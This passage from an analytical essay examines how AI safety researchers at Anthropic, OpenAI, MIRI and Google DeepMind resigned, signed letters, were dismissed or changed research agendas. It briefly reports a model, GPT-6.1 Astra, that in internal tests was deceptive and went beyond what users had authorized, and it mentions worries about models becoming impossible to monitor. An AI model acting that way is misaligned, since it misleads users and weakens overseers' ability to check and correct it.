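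He also kept his shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that in November he told an audience at Stanford that the shares were "blood money" and that he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organizations. His sacrifice is some evidence that he was sincere, but the OpenAI shares made it easier to afford, and a colleague with the same opinions but no such shares might have waited two more months.

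His complaint was about where Anthropic was heading. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. After four months he had few ties to his colleagues, and I know of no sign that he tried to change the company's course before leaving. Hirschman would say he lacked the loyalty that delays exit.

Two senior colleagues then publicly agreed with him but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. Earlier resignations had not drawn such support from current employees, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling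 with our lives'*. Departures also prompted people who stayed to speak up in East Germany.

I think Anthropic's position in the market helps explain why it has had few public exits and so many outspoken employees. An OpenAI researcher who wants a more cautious employer can go to Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher with the same wish can find plenty of well-paid jobs, but few at a company she would trust more. Although she is rich and in demand, she resembles Hirschman's captive member where the agenda is concerned. Coxon and Sharma both left without joining another large AI company.

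Within a week of Coxon's announcement, the chief executives of both companies had called for slower development, and Altman had agreed to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The resignation made it harder for them to say nothing, but they also had other reasons to act. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the industry all summer, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown just before Coxon resigned.

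### A letter the companies endorsed

The largest collective statement by AI staff came in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Its 1,224 initial signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

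It is doubtful whether the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and so did Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Junior researchers who signed were therefore agreeing with their companies' leaders, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency employees who signed a letter the year before had publicly accused theirs.

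The signatories said that no company could realistically slow down alone. If they were right, persuading one employer would achieve little, because its rivals would carry on, and it made sense to direct voice at the government instead. Staff and management can sincerely want the same rule for everyone while disagreeing about what their own company should do in the meantime. The letter avoided that question, which is probably why so many people signed.

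Andrew Trask compared the first evening's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces his count:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

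Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. We would expect this if worried people had been moving to Anthropic for five years, but also if people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. The totals include sales and office staff, so the shares among researchers must be higher.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. Zvi replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. Some of those who signed said more in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down".

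### Three dismissals, a cancelled model and a resignation

On September 10, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. The next day, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Balesni and Korbak, along with Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing".

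OpenAI said Korbak, Balesni and Wang had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said the only reason the company gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said someone at the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which she had once needed access to for her work. All three called the company's reasons a pretext.

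Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the details. It would help to know whether the company had kept other people who handled information the same way but had not criticized it. In both accounts, OpenAI objected to how the researchers dealt with information or outsiders, and neither gives the blunt posts as the official reason.

In a parting letter the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with all of this. None of the models described earlier includes an employer who accepts an argument but dismisses the person who made it. If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals had nothing to do with the argument, so the models don't need to explain them.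 If the researchers are right, their former colleagues will learn that the company may dismiss them even when it agrees with them and they have good prospects elsewhere.

The researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Zvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people at OpenAI were not commenting on the affair. They may have been afraid, but they may also have lacked the facts or been following legal advice. A better test of fear is whether OpenAI's staff keep posting criticism of the company as often as they did in September.

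Days before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

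OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the most consequential result of safety staff's work all year, and nobody had to resign or sign a letter to get it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers had flagged the model's behavior during testing. None of the reports describes a protest. Korbak had been among the louder critics of how hard the Astra models were to monitor, but nothing shows that his objections influenced the decision. The simplest explanation is that the test results persuaded executives, who had little reason to resist. A model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had a cheaper new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to release that week instead. The case shows that staff can stop a release by producing evidence, at least when the commercial loss is tolerable and the company is already under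 scrutiny.

The decision did not satisfy David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 releases of its most advanced models. In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he announced that he had quit because, he said, the company's culture was broken. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards, and wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he had hired a public relations firm but said speaking out was his own decision.

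OpenAI answered the same week. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it said it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and holding back models when it needed to slow down. It did not agree to give up the practice Robinson had criticized. The bargaining theory predicts that people with good exit options will get answers, and Robinson did get one, though issuing a statement through a spokesperson is far easier than changing course.

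### Research direction and company conduct

In these disputes, some people objected to the direction of the research and others to how the company behaved.

| Who | Main objection | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached. | Conduct |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI gave safety research too low a priority. | Mostly direction |
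| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. | Conduct |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Values did not reliably govern actions. | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Both companies were racing to build self-improving AI. | Direction of the whole company |
| The three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Models might become impossible to monitor, and OpenAI might exclude outside auditors. | Both |
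| David Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI released models first and fixed them later. | Mostly conduct |

Nobody in the table resigned because they thought a company had chosen the wrong method of safety research, such as interpretability instead of testing. Leike came closest, but he objected to how much safety research OpenAI did. The three dismissed researchers had a technical concern, but OpenAI said it agreed with them. They feared that new designs would stop models from writing out their reasoning in words, which now lets people check some of it.

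Disputes like Ruth and Anton's surely happen at these companies too. A researcher who prefers another method can transfer internally or join a rival, and has no reason to write an essay about it. The public record therefore contains much more about people who had stopped trusting their employer than about those who thought it had picked the wrong experiments.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report concerns at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It covers staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1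 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53 protects some complaints about conduct but almost no disagreement over research direction. It gives no protection to a researcher who tells her director that interpretability will not produce usable safeguards in time. She would probably be covered if she reported that the company had skipped a test promised in its published safety framework, because the act requires large developers to follow those frameworks. There is a fair reason for this limit, since a director could hardly run a laboratory if every rejected proposal came with legal protection. But it means that researchers who disagree about direction depend on their employer's tolerance.

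The act also does not cover most of the voice described here. Coxon worked on pre-training and announced his views on X, and Robinson wrote in a magazine. METR is a private nonprofit, not an authority listed in the act, so talking to it would not by itself have protected Korbak or Balesni. They might have a claim if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for a protected report made inside the company.

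### Whether to stay

People who agree about the danger still disagree about whether concerned staff should work at these companies. Those who stay argue that AI development will continue without them and that a less careful company might win. Marks said companies keep building because of this fear and commercial pressure. This is the argument for staying to prevent the worst, made for a whole company as well as for one person.

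The work the dismissed researchers did before OpenAI fired them is probably the best evidence for staying. They worked on the pacing letter, the Hugging Face investigation, and a common standard for keeping models monitorable. The investigators needed internal records and someone who understood them, which a former employee could not have supplied. The Astra tests also needed people inside the company to run them.

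Coxon gave the main argument for leaving when he told AFP in November that he would have liked to do safety research but there was not enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down. His choice was easier to defend because he worked on pre-training, so by quitting he stopped helping to build what he feared. A safety researcher who quits may also stop work that would have made AI less dangerous. But if Coxon is right about how little time is left, that work will not be ready in time.

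Critics of staying can also point out that safety staff make a company look more careful than it is. Robinson spent years writing the reports that accompanied OpenAI's releases, and he came to think that the releases were reckless. Korbak enjoyed being allowed to complain, much as James Thomson enjoyed being his superior's "favorite dove" while the war went on. But OpenAI dismissed Korbak, whereas the White House kept its doves, so Korbak may have been more troublesome than Thomson.

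Outsiders can reach many more people than insiders. Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Much of that attention came because he had just resigned, which he can't do again. Hubinger's posts reached fewer people, but he still works on the problem and can object to future decisions for as long as Anthropic tolerates it.

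## What has happened in safety organizations built around one agenda?

Before joining Anthropic, Evan Hubinger was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that hired people for one kind of work. Its leaders thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to build a safe superhuman AI, and they employed mathematicians and programmers to develop the missing theory. A researcher who stops believing in such a theory has no other department to move to, and few other employers want the same work. She might earn more as a programmer but, like Anton, would have to leave the field. We expect people in her position to keep quiet more often than researchers at OpenAI, or to end up defending an agenda they had doubted.

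MIRI nevertheless cut back or abandoned three research programs between 2017 and 2024. Its leaders announced two of these changes. In the third case, the researcher in charge explained publicly, before the leaders did, what had gone wrong.

### A program its own leader gave up

In 2016 MIRI began to study how people could use very advanced machine learning systems safely, alongside its older work on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, which it calls agent foundations. Jessica Taylor had proposed the new program and officially led it. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), she explained why she had stopped. She had chosen its eight problems because they seemed important and might be solvable, but she had no strong sense that they could be solved. One approach she had tried now looked like a dead end.

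Taylor also admitted that she had spent most of her time on other research, which made "the official story somewhat misleading". In a survey that measured only effort on the assigned agenda, this would have counted as neglect. But she spent part of that time on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) lists it among the institute's contributions.

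We can't tell whether Taylor or her superiors lost confidence in the program first. The year after Taylor gave her explanation, MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the institute had cut the program back because it seemed less tractable than the others. But Nate Soares, the executive director, had lowered his expectations before she gave it. He forecast MIRI's progress in each research area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For the two areas that covered most of Taylor's program, he had forecast 3 for 2016, and the actual scores were 1 and 2. In March 2017 he forecast 1 for both, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

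Taylor had little to lose by speaking up in this case. She had other work at MIRI that she preferred, and her director expected little from the program. The program had also been her own idea, so no colleague could take the criticism personally.

### Results that outsiders could not see

In 2017 MIRI also began a more ambitious program, based on ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge set of numbers a little at a time until the network performs well. Nobody designs how the finished network works inside. MIRI wanted to build AI on a different foundation that people could understand from the start.

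In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. It worried that insights into safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Researchers had reported that this worry made them hold back from promising ideas and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time.

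In the announcement, MIRI acknowledged that it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, and persuade donors. It did not mention how secrecy might affect its researchers' careers, although other employers would have just as much trouble assessing them.

Secrecy would hurt the stronger researchers most. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the institute's researchers are worth 100 to another laboratory, half are worth 40, and staying is worth 80 to each of them. If they publish, the laboratory can tell them apart, so it offers 100 to the stronger ones, who can then credibly threaten to leave, and 40 to the weaker ones, who can't. If nobody publishes, the laboratory offers everyone the average, 70, which isn't enough to make anyone leave. The stronger researchers have then lost their exit option, while the weaker ones get better offers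 than before.

The effect was probably uneven, because some of MIRI's staff kept publishing. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Hubinger listed eight pieces he had written that year, many of them about proposals for aligning AI systems like those that companies were already building. An outside employer could read them. A colleague who had spent the year on unreleased code could show that she was a good programmer, but not that she was a good safety researcher. In such a small field, a recommendation from someone well known may have partly made up for this. I know of no study comparing what happened to staff who published and staff who didn't.

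Secrecy also makes it harder to judge why people support an agenda. Outsiders saw almost none of MIRI's work, so nobody could compare their opinions of it with the staff's to tell whether the staff had been persuaded or were rationalizing. MIRI acknowledged that even insiders had to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

MIRI was also likely to attract people who already agreed with its agenda. In its 2018 announcement, it told potential applicants that if its earlier theories did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. Many of the staff who believed in the agenda may therefore have done so before they were hired.

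### Taylor's account of speaking and silence

Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor wrote that she had said little in public until then, "to a large degree because I've been afraid". She decided to speak after a former member of another group, Leverage Research, published a similar account and readers received it well.

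While at MIRI, Taylor disagreed with its leaders about how soon AGI would arrive and how much to keep secret. She recalled that people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. Someone discouraged her from publishing an estimate of AGI's arrival, arguing that open discussion would bring it sooner. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she said that they had to go through Soares, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Under such a rule, a critic can't easily find out whether her colleagues share her doubts about the research, so she would struggle to organize a joint letter.

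Fear of losing her salary does not explain Taylor's silence. Google had offered her a machine learning job before she joined MIRI in 2015, and she had accepted lower pay to work on AI safety. She also kept quiet for years after leaving, when MIRI could no longer dismiss her. But her social life was mostly in the same community as her employer, and she was still part of that community after she changed jobs. In the discussion of her account, she said a funder's representative had told her that her new organization was more likely to get money if she wrote fewer accusatory posts, though she was not sure she believed this.

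Taylor also described months in which she found it hard to reject the leaders' view and suspected that the fault was hers. She thought MIRI probably wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgment over an organization's. That suggests MIRI selected people who would defer to it, though this is one person's guess about why she was hired. She thought she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google.

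Several people disputed parts of her account. Soares believed she was reporting her memories truthfully but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had understood him to say that the components of AGI probably already existed and somebody only had to put them together. An edit to *Occupational Infohazards* records his reply that he had not meant to call this likely. A colleague who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period agreed that some research had become secret and that MIRI's leaders had tried to convince staff that AGI might be near. But this colleague thought the leaders were sincere, and did not remember any rule against knowing in broad terms what others were doing.

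MIRI's own documents support parts of both accounts. They confirm that secret research became a larger part of its work in 2017. MIRI also said openly that year that its researchers had no consensus about when AGI would arrive, which suggests they could hold different opinions but doesn't show how free they felt to argue for them. The 2018 policy was meant to let researchers share ideas freely among themselves before anyone worried about outsiders. A rule against asking colleagues about their work would have defeated that purpose, though Taylor had left by then and the rules may have changed.

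The fiercest dispute was about Taylor's health. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and attributed it partly to the pressure and secrecy at MIRI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a circle of people critical of MIRI was mainly responsible for her breakdown and several others. Taylor denied this. Outsiders can't settle what caused her illness, and knowing the cause would not show whether the rules she described existed. Her illness makes her account harder to use as evidence. She also called one of her worst fears of retaliation a cognitive error, though a mistaken fear can still keep someone quiet.

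Readers' votes give some idea of how much speaking out hurt Taylor. She reports that her first account had a score above 200 before Alexander commented, and that by the time she wrote the follow-up, it had dropped to 61 and his comment had reached 382. Some voters may have wanted to punish a critic, while others may have thought, as Yudkowsky did, that she had left out something important. Whatever the voters' reasons, anyone at MIRI with a similar story would have seen the scores.

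Taylor had publicly called her own research program unproductive in 2017, but she waited four years to describe how MIRI treated disagreement. Some of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction between criticizing the work and criticizing how their organization was run. A laboratory's staff can therefore have lively technical arguments and still be afraid to criticize its management.

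### When the leaders lost hope

In 2018 MIRI wrote of its new program that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In 2019 it expressed disappointment with the concrete results, and in 2020 Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. MIRI attributed the growing pessimism to its senior staff. Junior researchers may have raised the same doubts first in private meetings, but there is no public record of it.

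Soares did not know whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard, or the team had gone about it badly. He and many others still had some hope for the theory. But he thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could pay off, so he preferred to look for something else.

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from research that particularly suited them. Others tried out new ideas, and a third group tried to rescue the program. This third group was in effect defending an agenda that two of its inventors no longer wanted to lead. They may have invested too much in the program to give it up. But Soares shared some of their hope, so they may also have judged the same evidence slightly differently. We can't choose between these explanations because nobody published what they privately thought before and after the announcement.

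Lack of money did not cause the change. Donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year and promised another $563,000, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. MIRI described this support as strong and held no formal fundraiser that winter.

Soares and Yudkowsky didn't defend the program they had invented because they could change MIRI's agenda and still be in charge afterward. A programmer who had joined to work on that agenda could not change it, and might have no place in the next one. In the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, people came to accept restrictions that they could not change.

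MIRI then made a larger change, turning toward policy in 2023. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained the decision in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024). He thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and research would probably have a lower priority than policy and communications. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do such different work.

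MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, whose members would continue their research independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce much in time. MIRI had considered alternatives, including sponsoring the team as a separate group. The organization, not the researchers, had given up the agenda. We don't know whether the researchers had argued against the change or would have preferred to stay.

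Other former staff found jobs elsewhere or started their own organizations. Hubinger went to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris cofounded Redwood Research. Both were already known outside MIRI. Former colleagues whose work stayed secret are harder to trace, so these two careers probably make leaving MIRI look easier than it was.

### Negative results at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published evidence against a method it had spent years on, and said it would work on the method less. The method uses sparse autoencoders to look for concepts inside a language model. The model represents text as long lists of numbers. A single concept, such as a harmful request, may affect many numbers, and each number may be involved in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of many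 thousands. Researchers hope each item will correspond to one concept that people can recognize. The team had released hundreds of these autoencoders in 2024 for others to use.

To test whether the method was useful, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training examples. It compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough.

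The probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Detectors built from the autoencoders' dictionary items did worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of requests. The autoencoders seem to lose some useful information when they rewrite the list. The team concluded that basic research on autoencoders should have a lower priority, and suspected that the whole field had invested too much in them. It still expected to use them for some purposes.

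In December 2025 the team described a broader move away from trying to fully understand how a network operates, and toward problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. But it did not abandon sparse autoencoders. That same month, Google DeepMind released a new collection of them, along with related tools, for its Gemma 3 models.

This team specialized in sparse autoencoders but did not defend them, which suggests that specialization alone does not make people defend an agenda. Its members had good exit options because their papers were public and other laboratories wanted their skills. They also did not need to leave, because Google DeepMind was not built around autoencoders. They could change methods together, as if in an internal transfer, and keep their jobs, their colleagues and their larger goal.

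Neel Nanda, who led the team, co-authored the negative results, so the change was also not a revolt against management. The published update does not show who first had doubts or whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Exit options | Observed response | Who changed the agenda | Alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's machine learning program, 2016–17 | Good for Taylor, who had published research and had once had an offer from Google. | She mostly did other research, then explained publicly why she had stopped. | Taylor and MIRI's leaders, in an unknown order. | She preferred theoretical work and had more promising problems to study. |
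| MIRI's undisclosed program, 2017–20 | Probably poor within the field for people whose work was secret, but better in ordinary programming. | Some left, some tried to rescue the program, and some moved to other projects. | Soares and Yudkowsky. | Results were slow and the leaders thought time was short. Money was not scarce. |
| MIRI's turn to policy, 2023–24 | Mixed for the agent foundations team, which had published but had few possible employers. | The team left and planned to continue independently. | MIRI's leaders. | The leaders had lost hope in research, and the public had become more interested in AI risk. |
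| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Good. | The team published evidence against its own method and turned to others. | The team, including its leader. | It had a clear test and a cheap alternative, and its employer had other work for it. |

The DeepMind researchers could easily leave, but they also had better evidence, so their exit options may not fully explain their candor. A skeptic on that team could point to a simple probe that did the job better, while a skeptic at MIRI had to argue about whether an unfinished theory would ever make AI easier to understand. Someone might report a clear test result but keep quiet about a vague suspicion, however easily they could leave.

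To separate the two explanations, we would need to study researchers with poor exit options whose agenda had just failed a clear test. Anton would be a good subject if his laboratory compared interpretability with testing and interpretability did worse. If he still defended interpretability, a lack of evidence could not explain why.

In all four cases, the people who changed the agenda had some authority over it. Taylor led her program, Soares and Yudkowsky led MIRI, and Nanda led his team. They could admit failure and help decide what to do next. None of the cases shows a junior researcher with poor prospects persuading reluctant leaders to change course. That may never have happened, or the leaders may have presented the result as their own change of mind.
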